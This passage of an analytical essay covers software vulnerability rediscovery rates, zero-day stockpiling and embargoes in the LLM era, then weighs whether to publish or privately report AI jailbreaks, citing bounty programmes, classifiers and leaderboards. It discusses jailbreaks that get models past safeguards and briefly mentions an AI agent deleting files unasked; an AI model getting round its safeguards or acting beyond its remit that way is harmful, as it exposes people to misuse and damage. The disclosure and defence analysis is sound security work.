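*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covered more years and all levels of severity, using 25,358 reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox. It separated flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, from flaws in development releases, which mostly testers use.

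| Software and years | Source | Severity | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | Herr and colleagues | High, critical | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) |
| Android, 2015–2016 | Herr and colleagues | High, critical | 21.9% (77 of 352) |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | Herr and colleagues | High, critical | 14.0% (66 of 472) |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | Herr and colleagues | Medium and above | 3.5% (2 of 57) |
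| Chromium stable, 2008–2022 | Atefi and colleagues | All | 8.6% |
| Chromium development, 2008–2022 | Atefi and colleagues | All | 4.3% |
| Firefox stable, 2012–2022 | Atefi and colleagues | All | 9.3% |
| Firefox development, 2012–2022 | Atefi and colleagues | All | 12.4% |

The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable. Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so the two rediscoveries counted do not include Heartbleed, the best-known one.

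Much of the variation in the other rows follows how long makers took to fix a flaw, because a slower fix leaves more time for a second person to report it. In Atefi and colleagues' data, fixes took an average of 12 days for Chromium's development releases, which have the lowest share of rediscoveries, and 103 days for Firefox's, which have the highest. The stable releases lie between them on both measures.

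The effect of severity is less clear. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finders, gave Herr and colleagues figures from its own records, which put the rediscovery rate at 16.9% for the most severe flaws and at 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels. That suggests the most severe flaws are harder to find. But Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws in both browsers were rediscovered more often than moderate ones, perhaps because larger rewards draw more people to look for them.

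Rediscoveries also come early. Among the Android flaws, 13.9% had been rediscovered after one month and 20.2% after three. For Chrome, the figures were 6.9% and 9.5%. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because rediscoveries stop being counted once a flaw is fixed, and many flaws are fixed quickly. Atefi and colleagues allowed for this by considering, for each day, only the flaws still unpatched. The chance of rediscovery still fell steeply over the first days and then stayed low for a long time.

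This is the best evidence against the random-order assumption. If every flaw were equally easy to find, and people kept searching at the same rate, the daily chance would not fall. Atefi and colleagues inferred that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. But the early cluster could have another cause, such as a recent code change that drew several people to the same place.

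### A private stock of zero-days

All of these counts cover people who report what they find. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, uses rarer data from a private group of researchers, who shared information on 207 exploits they had collected as zero-days between 2002 and 2016. Each exploit is a piece of code that uses one or more vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart determined which of these vulnerabilities had since become public.

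Over the 14 years, 83 of the 207 flaws, or about 40%, had become public. The group had disclosed eight of these itself, so outsiders account for 75, or 36%. Ablon and Bogart also imagined an owner who checks the stock at regular intervals and throws out whatever has become public. The median loss between checks was 5.76% of the stock with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. They estimated separately that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else exposes it.

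The average life of 6.9 years and the yearly loss of 5.76% seem inconsistent. The 6.9 years come from a model in which every exploit has the same constant risk of exposure, 0.145 a year. In that model, about 13.5% of the exploits (1 − e^(−0.145)) become public each year, more than twice the 5.76%.

Most of the gap comes from which exploits each calculation includes. The model uses 127 exploits with known dates that were either still secret or exposed by others. The yearly figure is a share of a larger stock, which includes exploits for products whose makers had stopped issuing fixes, exploits that no longer worked because developers had rewritten the code, and exploits of uncertain status. In a typical year, secret exploits that could still be exposed made up about 48% of the stock, and newly exposed ones about 6%. So roughly 11% of the exploits that could have been exposed that year were.

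Using a median probably explains the rest. Losses varied widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, and a median gives no extra weight to the worst years. This affects the 90-day figure more, because many short periods contain no exposures. The median for 30-day periods is zero.

The chance of rediscovery in the first year matters more to a white hat who has just found a flaw. Of the 127 exploits, 26 became public within a year of the group finding the flaw, or about 21% after allowing for exploits too recent to follow for a full year. In each of the next three years, around 10% of the remaining exploits became public. The numbers are small, and Ablon and Bogart thought a constant risk fitted well enough, but the higher first-year rate matches the early cluster in the browser data. It is also almost the same as the 22% from Rescorla's fit, though this is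 partly luck, since counting the exploits of uncertain status would lower the 21%.

The measured rate of rediscovery would be higher if it included people who find a flaw and keep quiet, because an exploit counted as exposed only when somebody mentioned the flaw in public. Ablon and Bogart list several reasons a finder might stay silent. Some sell to governments, some save flaws for hacking contests with large prizes, and some wait until the maker stops supporting the product. Others find the maker too difficult to deal with, or belong to circles that disapprove of publishing. Nobody can count these silent finders, and black hats are likely to be among them.

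### Should governments keep zero-days?

Governments facing Rescorla's choice have an added reason to keep a flaw secret, because they can use it for spying or police work. US agencies decide such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which weighs a flaw's usefulness against the danger of leaving the public exposed to it. That danger grows with the likelihood that an adversary will find the same flaw.

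Ablon and Bogart gave arguments for and against stockpiling vulnerabilities. Stockpiling is reasonable because vulnerabilities last a long time and are rarely rediscovered. Publishing one also gives users little extra protection if the same product usually contains another. But rediscovery is still possible and could have severe consequences, so some would keep a vulnerability secret only when confident that nobody else will find it. Ablon and Bogart did not choose between these positions, though they thought stockpiling might well make sense for those who want to attack.

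Herr and colleagues leaned towards disclosure. They disputed that the yearly rate was as low as 6%, and said their own rates, from 10.8% to 21.9%, should make policymakers re-examine the standards for keeping flaws secret. But they removed a passage from their first version that applied these rates to an estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency (NSA) held. No public research showed how the NSA's flaws differ from ordinary ones, so they could make no strong claim about them.

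That caution is right, and the browser rates could be too high or too low for agencies. Agencies probably hold flaws that are harder to find than the average browser bug, which would make the rates too high. But the rates include only rediscoveries made before the maker issues a fix, often within weeks. A flaw that a government keeps secret gets no such fix, so others have years to find it.

Neither study measured the overlap between two governments' secret stocks, which matters most here. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock with public knowledge. They thought the overlap between two private stocks might be higher, because the groups holding them use similar methods, or lower, because a group that already has a few exploits for a target has little reason to look for more. Counts of duplicate reports don't measure this overlap either, since they mostly record white hats finding what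 other white hats have found. Atefi and colleagues identified 55 browser flaws that attackers had used, and these differed from the flaws that outside finders reported. In Firefox, for example, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, which seldom appears in outsiders' reports. Fifty-five cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that black hats and white hats partly look in different places.

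### Duplicate reports in the age of AI

The random-order assumption is harder to defend now that AI systems find many vulnerabilities, because two people who give the same model the same code are hardly searching independently. In April 2026 this led open-source developers to ask whether embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy while a maker prepares a fix, still have a purpose.

Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, raised this question on oss-security, a mailing list about the security of open-source software. He coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects and was receiving a flood of reports from people using large language models (LLMs). He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw an LLM had found, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that LLM companies train their models on users' conversations, so that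 one user's find might later help another. Greg Dahlman replied that the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a new model, but Stanley said his own projects allow up to 90 days.

Jacob Bachmeyer went further and proposed treating every flaw found by an LLM as already public, because anyone who asks the model a similar question will get a similar answer. Other developers' experience supported him. Clemens Lang said independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws during embargoes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel, was seeing duplicates within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs arrived more than once.

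A duplicate rate of one third would be well above any of the browser rates, but it is one developer's impression, with no stated period. The firm ROI AI disagreed that duplicates were common. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of all reports were duplicates, the chance of finding none in twelve would be less than 1%. At a rate of 10%, the chance would be 28%, so the firm's experience is compatible with the older measurements. The project may also not have checked the reports yet.

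If duplicates have become more common, it is probably because more people are searching, which raises the chance that someone finds any given flaw, and because they use the same few models, which raises the covariance. The second effect may not last. Once a project has fixed the flaws that current models find easily, duplicates should become rarer until a stronger model can easily find others.

Willy Tarreau, another open-source developer, doubted that the model's strength matters much, since a determined person can run a small model several times and guide it. He had already largely stopped using embargoes and was releasing fixes quickly, leaving unneeded details out of the descriptions. He thought embargoes now harm security because users stay exposed while developers wait. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed the Linux kernel project and the makers of three widely used DNS servers (BIND,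 Unbound and PowerDNS) among those who seemed to agree with Stanley.

Unlike Rescorla's white hat, these developers were going to publish a fix in any case and had to decide how long to wait, so the rediscovery rate over days or weeks matters more to them than the rate over a year. If a second group typically finds a flaw within a week, an attacker could also have it for much of a 90-day embargo. A rediscovery rate of one third is less decisive for someone choosing between disclosure and permanent silence, because under Rescorla's rule disclosure would still be worthwhile only if private exploitation did more than twice as much damage as public exploitation.

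LLMs also increase the damage after disclosure. Bagnall pointed out that they make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack, so it has become more important for everyone to patch at the same time. ROI AI objected that publishing reports early helps attackers and puts developers under more time pressure. Bagnall thought that whether to publish early might depend on how users install updates. Some programs on his colleagues' workstations update themselves, while upgrading the cloud software OpenStack seems to keep some of those colleagues busy full-time. A short embargo does little harm to users of the self-updating programs, but it could leave OpenStack's users exposed to a published flaw for much longer.

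## Publishing jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models

An AI flaw is a reproducible way that an AI model or system behaves unsafely or breaks its developer's rules. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as help with building a weapon. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. Like Rescorla's white hat, someone who finds a jailbreak must decide whether telling others will prevent more harm than it causes.

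Jailbreaks differ from software vulnerabilities in who needs the fix. The owner of a vulnerable computer is the likely victim of an attack and so has a reason to install the patch. With a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the person using the model, and the victims are elsewhere. Attackers won't install a fix that stops them, so it works only if the developer can impose it. (An attack that hijacks someone else's AI assistant is closer to the software case, because the assistant's user wants the fix.)

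Fixes for AI models are also less complete than software patches, which usually remove the flaw. Developers respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model to refuse, or by training a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Both methods make the jailbreak fail more often, but they may also block some harmless requests.

### Private reports and hosted models

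Rescorla compared keeping quiet with publishing a flaw and its fix together. A finder can instead tell only the developer, who may then fix the flaw without describing it publicly. Rescorla doubted that such software fixes would stay secret, because black hats could study the patch. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so users don't have to install a patch that attackers could study. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, count this kind of central control among the conditions that favour defenders.

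The following example applies Rescorla's rule to a jailbreak, using invented numbers. Rescorla did not consider jailbreaks or work out the case of a private report. Suppose publishing a jailbreak while it still works would cause damage of 100 before the developer fixed it (C_pub). A black hat who found it first would do 40 in secret (C_priv) on top of that 100, and the chance of this happening within a year is 50%. The expected damage is then 0.5 × 140 = 70 from silence and 100 from publishing without warning. Publishing would be better only if the chance of a black hat finding the jailbreak were above 100/140, or 71%, so silence is better under his rule.

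If the finder reports the jailbreak privately and the developer fixes it in two weeks, a black hat has a 5% chance of finding it before the fix. The damage would then be 20, so the expected damage is 1. The fix also blocks some harmless requests, which adds a harm of 4. The total is 5, far less than the harm from either silence or publication. If the two-week chance is proportional to the yearly one, silence does less harm than private reporting only when the chance of rediscovery within a year is below about 3%.

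The finder could still publish after the fix. If attackers then adapted the method and did damage of 10, the total would be 15. Publishing would be worthwhile if its benefits exceeded 10, for instance because other developers repaired their own models.

Anthropic fixed a flaw in this way in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over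 99% of cases and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and the company later found that several weaker models could identify them too. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, but if it is right, C_priv and C_pub were both close to zero, and the suspension probably harmed users more than attackers would have. Rescorla's table has no entry for a government's reaction to a report. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique.

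Anthropic is now drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes scoring a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. The first two criteria correspond roughly to the size of C_priv and C_pub. Ease of obtaining the jailbreak is related to p_r, the chance of rediscovery, but it has different implications for the developer and the finder. If a jailbreak is already widely available online, the developer needs to fix it urgently, but the finder adds little harm by publishing it again.

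Estimating the damage is difficult because some jailbreaks also make a model less capable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some methods cut a model's score on PhD-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. But in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, answers obtained with universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

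### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run a copy. If someone reports a flaw privately, the developer can fix it in the next release, but attackers can keep using the old one. The finder still has to choose between staying silent and publishing a flaw that the developer can't fix in existing copies.

If C_pub is 300 for the same invented jailbreak because it keeps working, the expected harm is 0.5 × 340 = 170 from silence and 300 from publication. The threshold is 300/340, or 88%, so the case against publishing is stronger than for the hosted model.

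But attackers may not need the jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and that whoever runs the model can switch off other safeguards. If nine-tenths of the damage would happen anyway, both damage figures shrink to a tenth. The threshold stays at 88%, but publication is now only 13 worse than silence, down from 130. A warning that stopped a few schools from relying on the model's refusals might be worth more than that.

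The table gives the costs for each choice before counting any benefits of publication.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Open-weight model, most damage happens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 70 | 170 | 17 |
| Report privately | 5 | 170 | 17 |
| Publish without warning | 100 | 300 | 30 |
| Report, then publish | 15 | 300 | 30 |

These figures cover each model separately, but a jailbreak may work on several. A guest on CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that carried over directly to leading systems. Someone who jailbreaks an open-weight model should therefore test hosted models or warn their developers before publishing, even if the open model's own developer can do little.

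### Whether others find the same jailbreak

Published jailbreak results report how many attempts succeeded, but not whether two people found the same jailbreak. They therefore don't support even the indirect inference Rescorla made for software about p_r, the probability that a flaw is rediscovered.

Many people are searching for jailbreaks. Anthropic estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 183 participants had spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of its safeguards. It then ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part, and four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Four independent successes in a week suggest that secrecy would not have protected that system for long, but they do not establish a rediscovery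 rate, since the teams may have used quite different methods.

An attacker can use any jailbreak that works and doesn't need to rediscover a particular one. Suppose a weakly defended model has 200 working jailbreaks and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each one in a year. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Fixing one of the 200 hardly changes that chance, and publishing one without a fix raises it only from 87% to nearly 100%. If a well-defended model has just two jailbreaks, the attacker's chance is about 2%. Fixing one halves that chance, while publishing one without a fix raises it from 2% to nearly 100%.

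Publication is therefore most dangerous for the best-defended models, and models' defenses differ enough for this to matter. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks on four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker using FAR.AI's tools could spend $58 to find one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

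Some of the successful attacks used components from public forums and code repositories. Two attackers who start from the same components are likely to find overlapping jailbreaks, much as two people who give the same model the same code may find the same bugs. The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

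Published jailbreaks can save attackers a lot of time. A tester at the UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model. Breaking another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The later model also had stronger safeguards, so the fortyfold difference does not reflect publication alone. The testers were experts, and the Institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Novices would therefore gain the most from a published jailbreak they could copy.

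### Whether fixes use up the supply

A software patch usually removes one flaw, but a fix for a jailbreak can also stop others that nobody has reported. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences that learn from a few examples of a new attack. Retraining a filter on those examples and many automatically generated variations of them substantially reduced the success of both the observed jailbreaks and ones unlike them. The retrained filter also refused modestly more harmless requests. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work once attackers adapted to it.

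Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but further testing uncovered two broad kinds of attack that still worked. Anthropic then built a new version and had people attack it for over 1,700 hours. In 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. In a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the old one. Anthropic therefore blocked more attacks without refusing more harmless requests, although its narrower fix for Fable 5 increased false alarms.

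On the other hand, the UK AI Security Institute had by late 2025 found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant. The evidence best fits the layered reading of the software results, in which defenders fix the flaws that a given amount of effort can find and better attackers then find others. Each new model can also bring new flaws, as new code does. But fixing jailbreaks can be worthwhile even if defenders never find them all, because an attacker who needs seven hours, or $14,000, is a smaller threat than one who needs ten minutes.

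Developers can also search for flaws before a model or safeguard is in use. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a program that offered rewards for universal jailbreaks in classifiers the company had not yet deployed publicly. If the company fixes such a flaw before release, neither private nor public exploitation can occur, so Rescorla's objection to finding flaws largely no longer applies.

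### Flaws that need no attacker

Many AI flaws harm people without anyone exploiting them. A hiring tool may rate women lower than equally qualified men, a chatbot may reveal one person's details to another, or an AI agent may delete files without being asked. The decision rule fits these cases badly because the harm occurs even if no black hat finds the flaw. If the hiring tool does damage of 10 a month, a year of silence allows damage of 120, whatever the value of p_r. Rediscovery would even help, since the second finder might disclose the flaw.

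Publication does little to help attackers in such cases, and it lets others act. Employers can stop using the tool, rejected applicants can challenge its decisions, and regulators can investigate. This holds for open-weight models too, because the people running the copies usually want to avoid the harm. They can switch to another model or add their own checks even if the developer offers no fix.

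Shevlane and Dafoe suggest applying their framework to unintended harms by replacing attackers with careless users or people who put other goals first. Publication may then spread a risky technology, but it can also draw attention to the danger. They add that the defect is in the technology itself, so researchers can sometimes delay publication until they repair it. This is a good reason to delay releasing a new model, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about one that is already harming people.

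Publishing some flaws of this kind can do harm. Once someone describes a reliable way to make a chatbot reveal personal details, others can use it deliberately, and job applicants could exploit a known bias in a hiring tool. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a form on which the person reporting a flaw states whether it has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. If the flaw has caused harm but couldn't be used this way, there is little reason for a long delay. If it has caused harm and could be used this way, the finder can warn the people affected while giving the exact method only to the developer.

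### Who should learn of a flaw

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its text-generating model GPT-2, and both OpenAI and its critics drew on ideas from software security to argue about the decision. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing afterwards, thought that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders, because makers can write a complete patch within weeks and deliver it easily, and because attackers are fairly likely to find the flaws themselves. But misuse of AI often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch will stop people from recognising each other by voice. Detecting AI output is only a partial remedy, since attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more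 often than in software security.

Their conclusion concerns research that gives people new abilities. A jailbreak of a hosted model is easier to deal with, because the developer can change the service for everyone. This is a good reply to the claim that AI flaws are hard to fix, but it supports reporting flaws privately more than publishing them. Software makers publish flaws partly so that users know to install the patch, which users of a hosted model don't need to do.

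Researchers often justify publishing a jailbreak by arguing that attackers already have it. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares jailbreaking to coercive control between people, reproduces a jailbreak whose creator had publicly taken credit for it. The paper defends this on the ground that jailbreaks circulate freely in communities devoted to them but have received little study elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports this defence for the jailbreak itself, since publication matters less in their view when attackers share knowledge readily. The defence is weaker for the paper's analysis, which was new to attackers and which the paper acknowledges might make such jailbreaks more effective.

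Developers prefer private reports, and for the most dangerous flaws they may insist on secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five questions about dangerous biology, and required a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers and findings. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. Secrecy makes sense where a published jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon, since C_pub could be enormous. But it keeps the finder from warning other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

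Those developers may not hear of the flaw otherwise. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Nine of the 12 allowed public disclosure, including programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so OpenAI's biology terms are stricter than usual. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers did not know where to report a flaw, and some jailbreaks appeared on social media instead.

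Longpre and colleagues propose a single form that can send a report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. This would suit jailbreaks that work on many models, because every developer could start on a fix before the method became public. But each extra recipient could leak the report. Longpre and colleagues reduce that risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting the finder choose who receives them, but they can't control what recipients do. A leak would matter more for an open-weight model, because its developer can't fix the existing copies.

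They also call for safe harbours, which protect researchers who test systems in good faith from legal action. Without this protection, a researcher may decide it is safer not to report a flaw, even one the developer could easily fix. A developer could fairly object that attackers might claim to be doing research. Conditions such as reporting promptly and not harming other users would prevent much of that abuse, though some cases would still be hard to judge. The law also limits what researchers can share. If a model produces sexual images of children, possessing the evidence may be a crime, and few of the 12 systems explained how to report such a flaw.

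*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* provides the best evidence for going beyond private reports. Every weakness FAR.AI found was to a known class of attack that other developers were already using defences against. Some companies had evidently not adopted those defences, so telling them privately about one more jailbreak might change little. A public comparison lets customers choose a safer model and gives regulators a minimum standard to demand.

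FAR.AI published prices, rankings and selected examples but held some attacks back. Attackers can use a ranking to choose which model to try first, but they can easily try several themselves, while a school or government department choosing a model usually can't test its safeguards so easily. Rescorla models disclosure as a single act, but someone who finds a jailbreak can publish how weak the model is without publishing the jailbreak.
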